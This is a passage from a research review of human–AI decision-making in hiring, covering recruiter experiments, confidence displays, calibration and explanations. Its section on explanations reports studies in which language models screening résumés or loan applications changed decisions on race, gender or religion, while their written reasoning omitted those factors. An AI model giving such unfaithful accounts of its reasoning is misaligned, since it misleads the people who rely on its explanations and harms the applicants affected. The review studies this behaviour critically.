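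Another assumption is that the recruiter sees a separate signal for each applicant, which is closer to a confidence display than to stated accuracy. Suppose instead that the recruiter sees only "interview" or "reject" and knows how often the tool is right overall. With *C* = 0.2, by the same reasoning, the recruiter would check every applicant if the tool were right 75% of the time and none if it were right 85% of the time. Joint accuracy would then drop from 100% to 85%, a far bigger fall than any in the table.

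### If the recruiter misjudges the tool

In the model, a recruiter's effort depends on how accurate they believe the tool to be. Dell'Acqua shows that algorithm aversion can therefore improve decisions. Suppose a recruiter mistakes the 87.5% tool in the table for the 75% one. The recruiter checks about half of the applicants instead of a quarter, and joint accuracy rises from 96.3% to 99.2%. The opposite mistake has a larger effect, lowering joint accuracy from 96.0% to 88.9%. The benefit of aversion depends heavily on effort always finding the truth, because otherwise a suspicious recruiter will also overrule good advice.

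*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) gives workers' beliefs about the AI an even larger role. In its model, a worker divides limited time between projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a better AI always increases what they achieve together, because the worker spends less time on each project and completes more of them. A better AI can reduce total performance only if the worker overestimates it. If the worker underestimates it, performance still improves, but more slowly.

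The two models differ on whether a better tool can do harm when the user judges its quality correctly, partly because Qi and Wang measure total output while Dell'Acqua measures accuracy per decision. An employer that wants to fill vacancies quickly may care more about output, but a rejected applicant would presumably care more about accuracy.

### The recruiters and the maths test

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each had at least a year of experience in HR recruitment. They reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based on maths ability alone. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

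He randomly gave each recruiter one of three tools or none. The 85% tool was the best algorithm from an earlier experiment with about 400 software engineers, and the 75% tool combined two middling ones. The third tool reported the right answer, and its users read that it was correct more than 99% of the time.

The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their tool, and learned after each one whether they had been right. The main results use only the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions from 162 recruiters. The figures in the table combine the averages for the group without a tool with his estimates of each tool's effect, which adjust for recruiters' characteristics.

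| | No tool | 75% tool | 85% tool | Over-99% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Correct if they had always followed the tool | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |

The tool's quality, or its description, clearly affected how often recruiters followed it. Recruiters also took longer with the 75% tool, and that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

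But neither of the better tools significantly reduced the time recruiters spent compared with having no tool. Recruiters clicked to uncover sections of the application, such as education. The number of clicks did not differ significantly between the 75% and 85% tools, and even recruiters with a nearly infallible tool clicked about as much as those with none. These results seem to fit better with the weaker tool slowing recruiters down than with the stronger one making them less attentive. Recruiters may have spent the extra ten seconds reading carefully, or wondering whether to believe a tool that they had just read was wrong a quarter of the time.

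### Did the weaker tool lead to better decisions?

Popular accounts say that recruiters did worse with good AI than with bad AI. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking", and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats the claim without qualification. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* goes further, saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

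The comparison with no AI is wrong. Recruiters with the 85% tool were right slightly more often than those without a tool, although that difference could be chance. The comparison between the two tools rests on a gap of one percentage point in yes/no decisions, with a *p* value of about 0.5. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points worse with the weaker tool to 4 points better. The model also predicts almost no gap in joint accuracy. With *C* = 0.2, it predicts that recruiters check 60% of applicants with a 75% tool and 32% with an 85% tool, but that joint accuracy is 96.0% and 95.9%.

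The tools differ only on a second measure, which also reflects how confident recruiters said they were. A decision scored 10 if the recruiter was extremely confident and right, 1 if extremely confident and wrong, and in between if less confident. The average was 7.08 without a tool. The weaker tool raised it by 0.29 points and the stronger one by 0.08 (*p* = 0.05 to 0.06 for the difference between them). Recruiters can score higher on this measure by being more confident when they are right or less confident when they are wrong, without changing any decision about whom to interview.

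Dell'Acqua writes that he registered both measures before the experiment. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the registration was under embargo, so he could not check what it contained.

Collins also points out that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done much better by always following it. They overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations and made about 74 correct decisions rather than 85. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one, so a net loss of about 11 means that roughly 18 overrides were harmful and 8 were useful. The recruiters caught about half of the tool's 15 mistakes. Most of their errors came from rejecting correct recommendations, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were inattentive.

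The same calculation gives a strange result for the 75% tool. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that a tool's accuracy and how often people agree with it limit how accurate they can be when using it. People who agree with a 75% tool on 53% of cases can be right at most 78% of the time, and only if they never follow a wrong recommendation. To reach 75.4%, the recruiters must have followed only about 5% of the wrong recommendations. I doubt that people who were right 72% of the time on their own could spot nearly all of the tool's mistakes. The 53% may measure something other than simple agreement, or the statistical adjustments may have shifted it, so I would not rely on it much.

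Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. In pooled comparisons from other fields, the better of the human and the AI also often does better alone than the two do together. But Dell'Acqua reduced the job to one measurable skill, and the recruiters knew nothing about applicants beyond what was in the file. Recruiters may have more to add when they know, for instance, that the hiring manager would accept someone without a degree.

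The recruiters may have overridden so much good advice because they overrated their own information. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that this was the main reason people gave too little weight to the AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The recruiters may also have worried about how relying on the AI would look. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes workers using an AI that was 85% accurate, better than any of them alone. When others could see how much they relied on it, about a quarter of those who would otherwise have beaten the AI no longer did. A freelancer paid for their judgement may well feel uncomfortable agreeing with an AI 40 times in a row.

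### Experience and learning

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker tool to experienced recruiters. The 75% tool raised accuracy by 3.1 points among those who said they had considerable experience, compared with 0.4 points among the rest. Both estimates are imprecise, and the gap between them is smaller than its standard error. Experienced recruiters also gained less from the near-perfect tool (10.9 points against 16.8), which is consistent with them overriding recommendations more often, but this gap could also be due to chance.

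The paper's abstract also states that recruiters with the weaker tool learned to work with it and improved. Big Think, a website that published Mollick's account, adds that those with the better tool did not improve. The results by stage of the task show neither pattern. The 75% tool's advantage over no tool was 3.3 points in the first 16 scored applications and 3.1 in the last 16. The 85% tool's advantage was 1.9 points and then 2.5. Recruiters without a tool improved by about 3 points over the same period, so people probably just got better at the task.

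### The number or the wording?

The descriptions that recruiters read differed in wording as well as percentage. The 85% tool had performed "very well", the company was "very pleased" with it, and it had made "a few" mistakes on close calls. The 75% tool had performed "well", the company was "pleased", and it had made "some" mistakes. Collins argues that any of these differences could have produced the effect, and suspects that the percentages had none. He proposes a new experiment that mixes the phrases and percentages, which could show whether describing the better tool more modestly keeps recruiters alert, so that employers would not need a worse one.

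*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports an experiment on detecting deception in which researchers varied the accuracy they claimed for a tool. Lowering the claim from 87% to 50% only slightly reduced people's trust in it and their own accuracy. Stating any accuracy increased trust, even when the figure was 50%.

There is less evidence on the wording. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, asked 750 online participants to act as recruiters and decide which students to interview, with help from an AI. Phrasing the recommendations positively or negatively made no significant difference, but participants agreed less with a tool that had a human-like identity. The study did not test different descriptions of the tool's record, so praise such as "very pleased" could still matter.

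The tools really did differ in accuracy, which is a more serious problem than the wording because the experiment cannot separate the effect of the description from the effect of better advice. Recruiters probably learned little about this difference from the eight practice rounds, since a 75% tool would make two mistakes in eight on average and an 85% tool just over one. But during the scored rounds, recruiters with the weaker tool would have seen more recommendations that looked wrong, and these alone could have slowed them down. To isolate the effect of the description, a researcher would have to give everyone the same tool and vary only the stated accuracy.

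Nobody appears to have done this with recruiters. Dell'Acqua's paper also seems to have no later version or direct replication, and work from 2026 still cites the 2022 version.

### Effort in other tasks

Experiments outside hiring suggest that better AI reduces people's effort, but usually not by enough to make decisions worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that fact-checkers put in less effort when the AI gave a confident prediction. The loss was too small to cancel the benefit of the better information, a result they contrast with Dell'Acqua's. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021), people agreed with the top suggestion of a stronger AI 64% of the time and a weaker one 45% of the time, yet their accuracy was almost the same (0.78 and 0.79). The recruiters' yes/no decisions showed the same pattern.

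Paying people to stay alert gets harder as tools improve. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which reports research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, calls this a contracting paradox. If an employer rewards recruiters for each mistake they catch and the tool is 75% accurate, one check in four finds a mistake, so the reward has to be worth at least four times the effort of a check. It has to be worth nearly seven times the effort if the tool is 85% accurate, and a hundred times if it is 99% accurate. Dell'Acqua offered recruiters the same bonus whichever tool they had.

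Employers can also make checking easier. In *Bias in the Loop*, some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an AI error. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than participants who only had to flag errors. Dell'Acqua's model suggests that the effort of checking could matter more than the tool's precision. With a 75% precise tool, halving the cost of effort from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces joint errors from 4% to 1%. Switching to an 87.5% precise tool while keeping the cost at 0.2 reduces them only to 3.7%.

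## Do confidence displays help people decide when to follow the tool?

A confidence display gives a separate figure for each applicant, unlike a tool's stated accuracy, so it could show a recruiter which recommendations to check. In several experiments, people followed an AI more when the display showed high confidence and less when it showed low confidence. It is much less clear whether this improved their decisions. The experiments also used tasks such as guessing incomes, checking facts and solving puzzles, not hiring.

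### Does 80% mean 80%?

A confidence display is well calibrated if the confidence it shows roughly matches how often the tool is right. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations at each of three confidence levels, and someone later works out which were right.

| Stated confidence | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| 95% | 80% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the recommendations. Here the groups are the same size, so the error is (5 + 2 + 15)/3, or about 7 points.

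The main problem, which that average doesn't show, is with the recommendations marked 95%. A recruiter expects 5 mistakes in every 100 of them but gets 20, and is least likely to check them. They are also hardly more reliable than the recommendations marked 80%, so recruiters have little reason to treat the two groups differently.

A small calibration error doesn't make a display useful either. This tool is right 71% of the time. If it showed 71% for every applicant, its calibration error would be zero, but the display wouldn't help the recruiter tell which recommendations to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a randomly chosen right recommendation has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%, and the tool in the table scores about 63%.

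### Why good calibration may not be enough

If a tool always recommends the likelier of two answers, calibrated confidence alone never gives a reason to override it. For example, if "reject" has a 55% chance of being right, "interview" has only a 45% chance. Overriding helps only if the recruiter has information the tool lacks. The display can show where that information is most likely to matter.

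People also misread probabilities when what they are looking for is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, and a tool recommends interviewing 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the others. It then recommends 40 suitable applicants and 95 unsuitable ones, so an "interview" recommendation is right only about 30% of the time. Yet the tool classifies almost 90% of applicants correctly, and a recruiter who knows that figure may assume that each interview recommendation is almost 90% likely to be right.

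Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Von Felten and colleagues describe a medical example. If 1% of women screened have breast cancer and the test has the same error rates as the tool above, only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Even doctors often think the figure is 80%, which is the share of women with cancer whom the test detects.

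A calibrated display would show 30% for the applicants on the interview list. A recruiter might then make the opposite mistake and dismiss one of them because 30% looks low, although that person is six times as likely to be suitable as the average applicant.

### Following confidence without deciding better

An early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), tested a well-calibrated confidence display. Seventy-two online workers predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, using profiles that listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more. For each case, they gave their own answer, saw information from the AI, chose between their answer and the AI's, and learned which was right. Half of them saw the AI's confidence as a frequency,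 such as being right 8 times out of 10 for similar people.

With the display, participants chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and apparently a little less often when it was below 60%. Without the display, they chose it about equally often at every level. The same pattern appeared when participants had to hand a case to the AI without seeing its answer. But the display didn't significantly change how many final answers were right.

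The participants' own judgment added little to the AI's. On their own they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI, and the AI was more accurate at every confidence level. When the AI's confidence was low, the participants usually struggled too. Even then, the AI was right in most of their disagreements, so keeping their own answer lowered their accuracy on average. When the AI's confidence was very high, they mostly agreed with it already, so following it more often changed few decisions.

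Zhang and colleagues told some participants that the model didn't use marital status, the most informative fact in the profile, to give them an advantage. This didn't significantly change how often they followed the AI. The advantage was small, though, because the model was almost as accurate without that fact (83% compared with 84%).

The finding on accuracy is weak evidence that confidence displays don't help. Only 36 people saw the confidence figures, nine in each of four versions of the task, so the researchers could easily have missed an improvement of a few points. Confidence also doesn't always change behaviour. In a question-answering study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), it did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer.

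### Can people learn that a display exaggerates?

Many displays are badly calibrated. Experiments in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) compared well-calibrated confidence with confidence that was too high or too low. People followed wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident and rejected correct advice more often when it was underconfident. In both cases, the AI's help improved their accuracy less.

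People can learn to correct for this if they quickly find out whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence figures meant. The AI was right half the time.

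| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower confidence when right) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants who saw inflated confidence judged the AI as accurately as those who saw the standard version. Participants who saw reversed confidence had much more difficulty, and 44% of them still got no more than 60% of their judgements right in the last 20 rounds.

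Li and Steyvers model this learning with two numbers for each person: *b*, their general trust in the AI, and *w*, how strongly they respond to its confidence. When the AI's stated confidence is *c*, the person believes the AI is right with probability *v*, where log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)). Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 accepts the stated confidence as the probability that the AI is right. The estimated averages at the start were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69.

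If a recruiter started with those averages and used the tool from the first table, they would treat 60% confidence as 71%, 80% as 83% and 95% as 93%. The tool is right 55%, 78% and 80% of the time at those levels, so the recruiter would trust it too much at all three. The largest error would be at 60%, where the display is supposed to make people careful.

In the model, a person then compares *v* with the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference. Without an outcome, neither number changes. The experiment also made learning unusually easy, because the AI's confidence differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. With the tool in the first table, an ideal observer could judge only 71% correctly, by assuming that every recommendation was right.

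### The AI's confidence and the person's own

People's confidence in their own judgement also affects whether they override a tool, and the display may change that confidence too. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 income predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its average confidence was also about 80%. Participants were right about 64% of the time alone. Half of them learned after each prediction whether it was correct.

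In the second block, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's confidence, even though they reported theirs before seeing the AI's answer to each case. Among those who got no feedback, it stayed closer after the AI was no longer available. The shift was smaller among those who got feedback.

Participants' confidence moved towards the AI's, but their accuracy didn't change, so their confidence became a worse guide to how accurate they were. In the first block, more accurate people were slightly more confident (*r* = 0.17), but by the second this link had disappeared. About three-quarters of participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level worsened their calibration. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with poorer calibration rejected more right advice and made slightly less accurate final decisions.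 Seeing a confident AI may therefore lead some people to trust their own judgement more.

These last results are only correlations, and every participant saw the AI's confidence. Working with an AI, or just getting used to the task, might have raised people's confidence even without the display. Li and colleagues argue against a general boost because some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, but ordinary fluctuation would lower some very confident people's confidence anyway.

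If the effect is real, it could matter when a recruiter hesitates over a borderline résumé. That hesitation is a good reason to reread the résumé, and seeing many 90% confidence figures in a row might make the recruiter less likely to hesitate. Explanations may have a similar effect. In a staged experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), they raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

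### When a tool keeps giving the same answer

The disease-classification experiment by von Felten and colleagues tested how people react when a tool errs mostly in one direction, though it had no confidence display. The 46 participants each used two tools. One was trained on equal numbers of cold, influenza and dengue cases. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers told participants that dengue was very rare, and chose cases so that each tool was right half the time. A hiring tool trained mainly on one kind of successful applicant could similarly favor that kind of applicant too often.

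With the balanced tool, relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58. Their sum, 1.13, suggests slight discernment. With the dengue-heavy tool, they averaged 0.12 and 0.75, and their sum, 0.87, suggests none. Adding the ratios is only a rough test here because participants had three answers to choose from. Participants seem to have noticed that the dengue-heavy tool was unreliable and ignored most of its advice, including the good advice.

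But the biased tool's advice still roughly doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue rather than a cold, compared with the balanced tool's advice. Over time, they also chose dengue more often before seeing any advice on a case. The study's design may explain some of this. The researchers drew the cases from data with equal numbers of each disease, so participants who took dengue's rarity into account may have scored worse.

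A confidence display can have the same fault as the tool behind it. Suppose a vendor had tested the hiring tool described earlier on equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants. Its "interview" recommendations would have been right 89% of the time. The vendor could then honestly set the display to show 89%, but for a job where only 5% of applicants are suitable, the same recommendations would be right 30% of the time.

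### High certainty persuades people even when it is uninformative

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI's verdict or do more research. Everyone saw a certainty percentage and could open two source documents. Some also read an explanation of the verdict, others read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest got neither. The researchers paired high and low certainty equally with right and wrong verdicts, so people couldn't use the percentage to tell which verdicts were right.

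Participants still used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low. They also used correct verdicts more often than wrong ones (73% compared with 36%), probably because they read the documents. Almost two-thirds opened both for every claim. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often participants used the verdicts, whether the AI's certainty was high or low.

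A real tool's stated certainty is usually somewhat informative, so following it would help more than it did here. Everyone in the experiment saw a percentage, so the results can't show the effect of adding one. Asking for more research is also easier than overriding the tool, because it doesn't commit anyone to the opposite answer.

### Misread forecasts on a hospital ward

People may not understand an uncertainty display at all. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool on 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One version showed only the most likely values. A second added a shaded band that widened as the forecast became less certain, with a button that explained it. A third also showed how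 accurate the previous month's forecasts had been.

Participants easily found the days on which the ward needed more or fewer nurses. They scored at least 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed days and wrong ones. But when asked which days had the most uncertain absence forecasts, they averaged 0.31 with the bands alone and 0.50 with the bands and the history. For the days with the least uncertain forecasts of care demand, they averaged 0.38 with the bands alone and 0.28 with both.

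The bands also reduced people's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale. People who couldn't tell which days were uncertain were probably doubting the forecasts in general, which doesn't help them decide which ones to check, although lower confidence would be reasonable if the forecasts were unreliable.

In a separate task, the tool suggested six changes to the staff schedule. Participants accepted 4.4 on average without explanations and 4.5 with them. Eye tracking showed that explanations drew a larger share of their attention to the suggestions and a smaller share to the schedule, where they could have checked whether the changes made sense.

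The study had only 16 participants, so the exact figures are uncertain. A simpler format might work better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin-cancer screening study by Cao and colleagues in which people relied on an AI more appropriately when they were shown its uncertainty as a frequency.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Language models can express doubt in words but often don't. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The models they tested asked for clarification in only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns that contained an instruction. The raw probabilities behind the AI's choices averaged 97%, but only 53% of the choices were right, a calibration error of 44 points. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was reduced the error to 15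 points.

The researchers then showed 210 people recorded turns and asked how they would respond. One group could see the board, and the others saw only the AI's messages. Those who saw the AI's usual message without the board accepted 78% of wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Another group without the board saw a precise description of the chosen piece, plus a phrase expressing doubt whenever the move was wrong. They accepted only 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones.

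People therefore understood the hedge as intended. But the researchers had used the correct answers to decide where to put it, and a real tool doesn't have those answers. When they placed it according to the model's own uncertainty, participants still deferred to the hedge but didn't make better decisions, and it could do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly, with a discrimination score of about 55%.

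Later papers differ in how they describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues on hedging phrases like "I'm not sure". According to Poelitz and colleagues, hedging made people accept less advice without making them more accurate, while Warren and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that hedging reduces overreliance. Both could be true, because people who accept less advice of every kind also accept less wrong advice.

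Recruiters may also overlook a hedge when it comes with a lot of other text. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations from a language model made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling which were right. A recruiter who reads "I'm not sure" followed by three fluent paragraphs about an applicant may mostly remember the paragraphs. If the tool gave a specific doubt, such as "the résumé mentions payroll but not for how long", the recruiter would at least know what to look for.

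### What might happen with recruiters

A search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no experiment comparing recruiters who saw a confidence display with recruiters who didn't. The closest work is a prototype by Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), described in *Humble AI in the real-world*. They hid random parts of each applicant's profile from the screening algorithm of a widely used hiring platform to see how much the score changed. This gave each applicant a set of possible ranks, each with a probability, instead of a single rank.

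The ranks of most applicants overlapped so much that the algorithm could hardly distinguish between them. The researchers compared the top 50 of 1,000 applicants under the ordinary score with the top 50 by average rank. Their figures imply that the two lists shared 41 applicants for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, 12 for a software developer job and none for a business development job. The comparison shows how fragile the scores are, although even a stable score can be wrong.

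Nair and colleagues showed the prototype to 30 people, including recruiters, HR professionals and policy makers. The prototype listed the applicants with the most uncertain ranks separately, and one participant warned that recruiters might blame applicants for the model's uncertainty. If so, the display could hurt people with unusual careers, whom screening models already tend to rank lower. The researchers didn't measure whether the display changed anyone's decisions.

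Recruiters would probably find it harder to use a confidence display well than participants in these experiments did. The people judging incomes and dots often learned within seconds whether the AI was right. Recruiters may wait months for feedback on a new hire and rarely get any on the people they reject, so they have little chance to discover that a tool is right only 80% of the time when it shows 95% confidence.

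It is also often unclear what the percentage should refer to. A hiring manager may want someone who can start on Monday, while HR wants someone who will stay for five years. Unless they agree on what counts as a good decision and record the outcomes, nobody can calculate a calibration error. A vendor can avoid the problem by stating confidence in something easier to check, such as whether a résumé shows three years of payroll experience. But the recruiter may read the figure as the chance that the applicant is worth interviewing.

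Recruiters also have little time. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent 20 to 30 seconds on each application, whereas Warren's participants spent about half an hour on eight claims. A low confidence figure is useful only if someone then looks more closely. A recruiter with 300 applications may instead start with the applicants who have the highest confidence figures and stop once the shortlist is full.

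## Do explanations help recruiters reject wrong recommendations?

In hiring experiments, explanations have not clearly helped people reject wrong recommendations. A low confidence figure can prompt a recruiter to check a recommendation, and an explanation could show them what to check. For example, if a tool recommends rejecting an applicant for lacking payroll experience and the résumé lists three years of it, the mistake should be easy to spot. But in one experiment, explanations made people agree with the tool more often, even when those people had important information that the tool lacked. The evidence on recruiters is thin because the experiments that measured decisions mostly used students and online participants.

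### Six kinds of explanation

Suppose a tool gives the average applicant for a payroll job a score of 50 and recommends interviewing anyone who scores at least 65. One applicant gets 62. Three years of payroll experience added 15 points, a degree added 5, and not having an Excel certificate took off 8. A top-factor explanation lists the largest of these feature weights. In a simple points system, the software can read these weights directly. In a more complicated model, the value of a degree may depend on the applicant's experience, so a common method called SHAP averages how much each feature changes the score across the different orders in which the features could be added.

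Highlighting puts similar information on the résumé itself, by shading the words that counted most. Criterion bars show how fully the applicant meets each requirement. A counterfactual describes a small change that would alter the result. If each year of experience is worth 5 points, one more year would raise this applicant's score to 67, enough for an interview. The Excel certificate would do the same, so one rejection can have several counterfactuals. A global summary describes how the tool ranks all applicants. A language model can also write out its reasoning in sentences. Some systems combine several kinds of explanation. *GESA* (2025) describes a matching system that offers a short summary, a breakdown of factors, counterfactuals and a comparison with the other candidates.

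| Explanation | What the recruiter might see | What they can check in the résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Top factors | "Payroll experience +15, no Excel certificate −8" | Whether the experience and certificate are there, but not whether the weights are right |
| Highlighted text | "Payroll" in dark orange, "volunteer" in pale yellow | Whether the shaded words matter and whether the tool overlooked others |
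| Criterion bars | "Payroll experience 100%, Excel 40%" | Each criterion |
| Counterfactual | "With one more year's experience: interview" | Only the starting point, that the applicant has three years |
| Global summary | "Ranks by skills, then experience" | Nothing, because the text is the same for every applicant |
| Written reasoning | A paragraph arguing for "reject" | Each fact cited |

To check a counterfactual explanation properly, the recruiter would have to change the résumé and run the tool again. Even a correct counterfactual shows only where the tool's cutoff is, and that cutoff may be wrong.

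### Accurate statements that leave out the real reason

Recruiters can find false statements in an explanation by checking it against the résumé, but this check can't show whether the stated reasons are why the tool made its recommendation. In an audit of 95 explanations from a job-matching platform, *JobMatchAI* (2026) reports no unsupported claims, but only 67 of the explanations mentioned the factor that contributed most to the match. A recruiter could have checked every statement in the other 28 and found no errors without learning the main reason for the match. The audit searched for keywords, so it may have missed some indirect mentions.

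Language models' explanations can omit factors that an employer would want to know about. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had models screen résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing only the signal reversed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

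Models often omit such factors from their explanations, but not always. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in applications. They looked for factors that shifted a model's decisions but that the model cited as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. In the hiring task, the factors they found moved acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 points. In many other tests, the seven models did cite the factor. In a lending example, the researchers changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion, yet the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one answer and a minor concern in the other. Someone who checked the ratio would have found it correct both times.

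Conversely, an explanation can reflect information that the tool used but the recruiter can't find in the résumé. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (Schellingerhout, 2024) describes participants who were confused by work experience that was in the database but missing from the résumé. They wanted each explanation linked directly to the résumé or vacancy.

### Wrong advice in the Regensburg experiments

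*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of explanations in hiring. In five online experiments, 1,403 people acted as recruiters looking for a head of quality management at an automotive company. They compared 16 two-page résumés with a list of selection criteria and marked each applicant as suitable or unsuitable. Half of the applicants met the criteria. A control group received no advice, while the other groups saw the results of a supposed prescreening that was right 75% of the time.

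The advice in the first two experiments came without explanations. They compared advice from a human colleague with the same advice from software called AI-Hire, and the source made little difference. The other three compared AI advice with and without an explanation. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, with all the advice groups in each experiment combined.

| Participants | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
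|---|---|---|---|
| 370 students (1a) | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| 242 HR employees (1b) | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| 328 students, heatmaps, 60 seconds per résumé (2a) | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| 143 students, heatmaps, no time limit (2b) | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| 320 students, criterion bars (2c) | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while correct advice raised it by 3 to 8. The HR employees followed wrong advice about 44% of the time, but people without advice made the same kind of mistake 32% of the time, so the advice added about 12 points. By the formula used for the earlier experiments, the advice determined about 18% of the HR employees' decisions, a smaller share than in Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's study. At these rates, the advice would have to be right about 79% of the time for HR employees to do as well as they did without it.

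On average, participants rated wrong advice as less useful and trustworthy than correct advice, and were less confident after seeing it. But in the first experiment, participants who followed wrong advice rated it about as highly as those who followed correct advice rated theirs.

### Adding heatmaps and bars

The heatmaps coloured words in the résumé, with darker shades for those that AI-Hire supposedly gave more weight. Some participants found them overwhelming and complained of time pressure, so Cecil and colleagues repeated the experiment without a time limit. They then tried simpler bars next to each criterion, which showed how far the applicant met it, in green at 100% and in red below that. They expected the bars to expose contradictions, such as an "unsuitable" verdict on somebody whose bars were all green.

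The researchers' regression results give an estimate of how often a typical participant would judge a typical résumé correctly in each situation. These estimates are slightly higher than the raw averages.

| | Wrong advice, unexplained | Wrong advice, explained | Correct advice, unexplained | Correct advice, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, 60 seconds | 59% | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Heatmaps, no time limit | 67% | 60% | 77% | 80% |
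| Criterion bars | 64% | 65% | 78% | 80% |

The three experiments do not clearly show that explanations reduce overreliance. If they did, the second column would be clearly higher than the first. It is higher in two experiments and lower in one, and none of the differences is significant (*p* = .12, .21 and .68). Each participant saw only about four wrong recommendations, so any one experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A rough pooling of the three gives an improvement of 1 or 2 points, with a 95% interval from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. Even a 6-point improvement would not make up for the drop of roughly 10 points caused by wrong advice.

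In the first heatmap experiment, people who saw advice with heatmaps were right 74.4% of the time, significantly more often than people with no advice (70.6%). Nearly all of this gain came from having advice, since people who saw the same advice without heatmaps were right 73.7% of the time. An employer who compared only the heatmap group with the no-advice group would probably credit the heatmaps. In all three experiments, the groups with explanations were right about 74% of the time, while someone who followed every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

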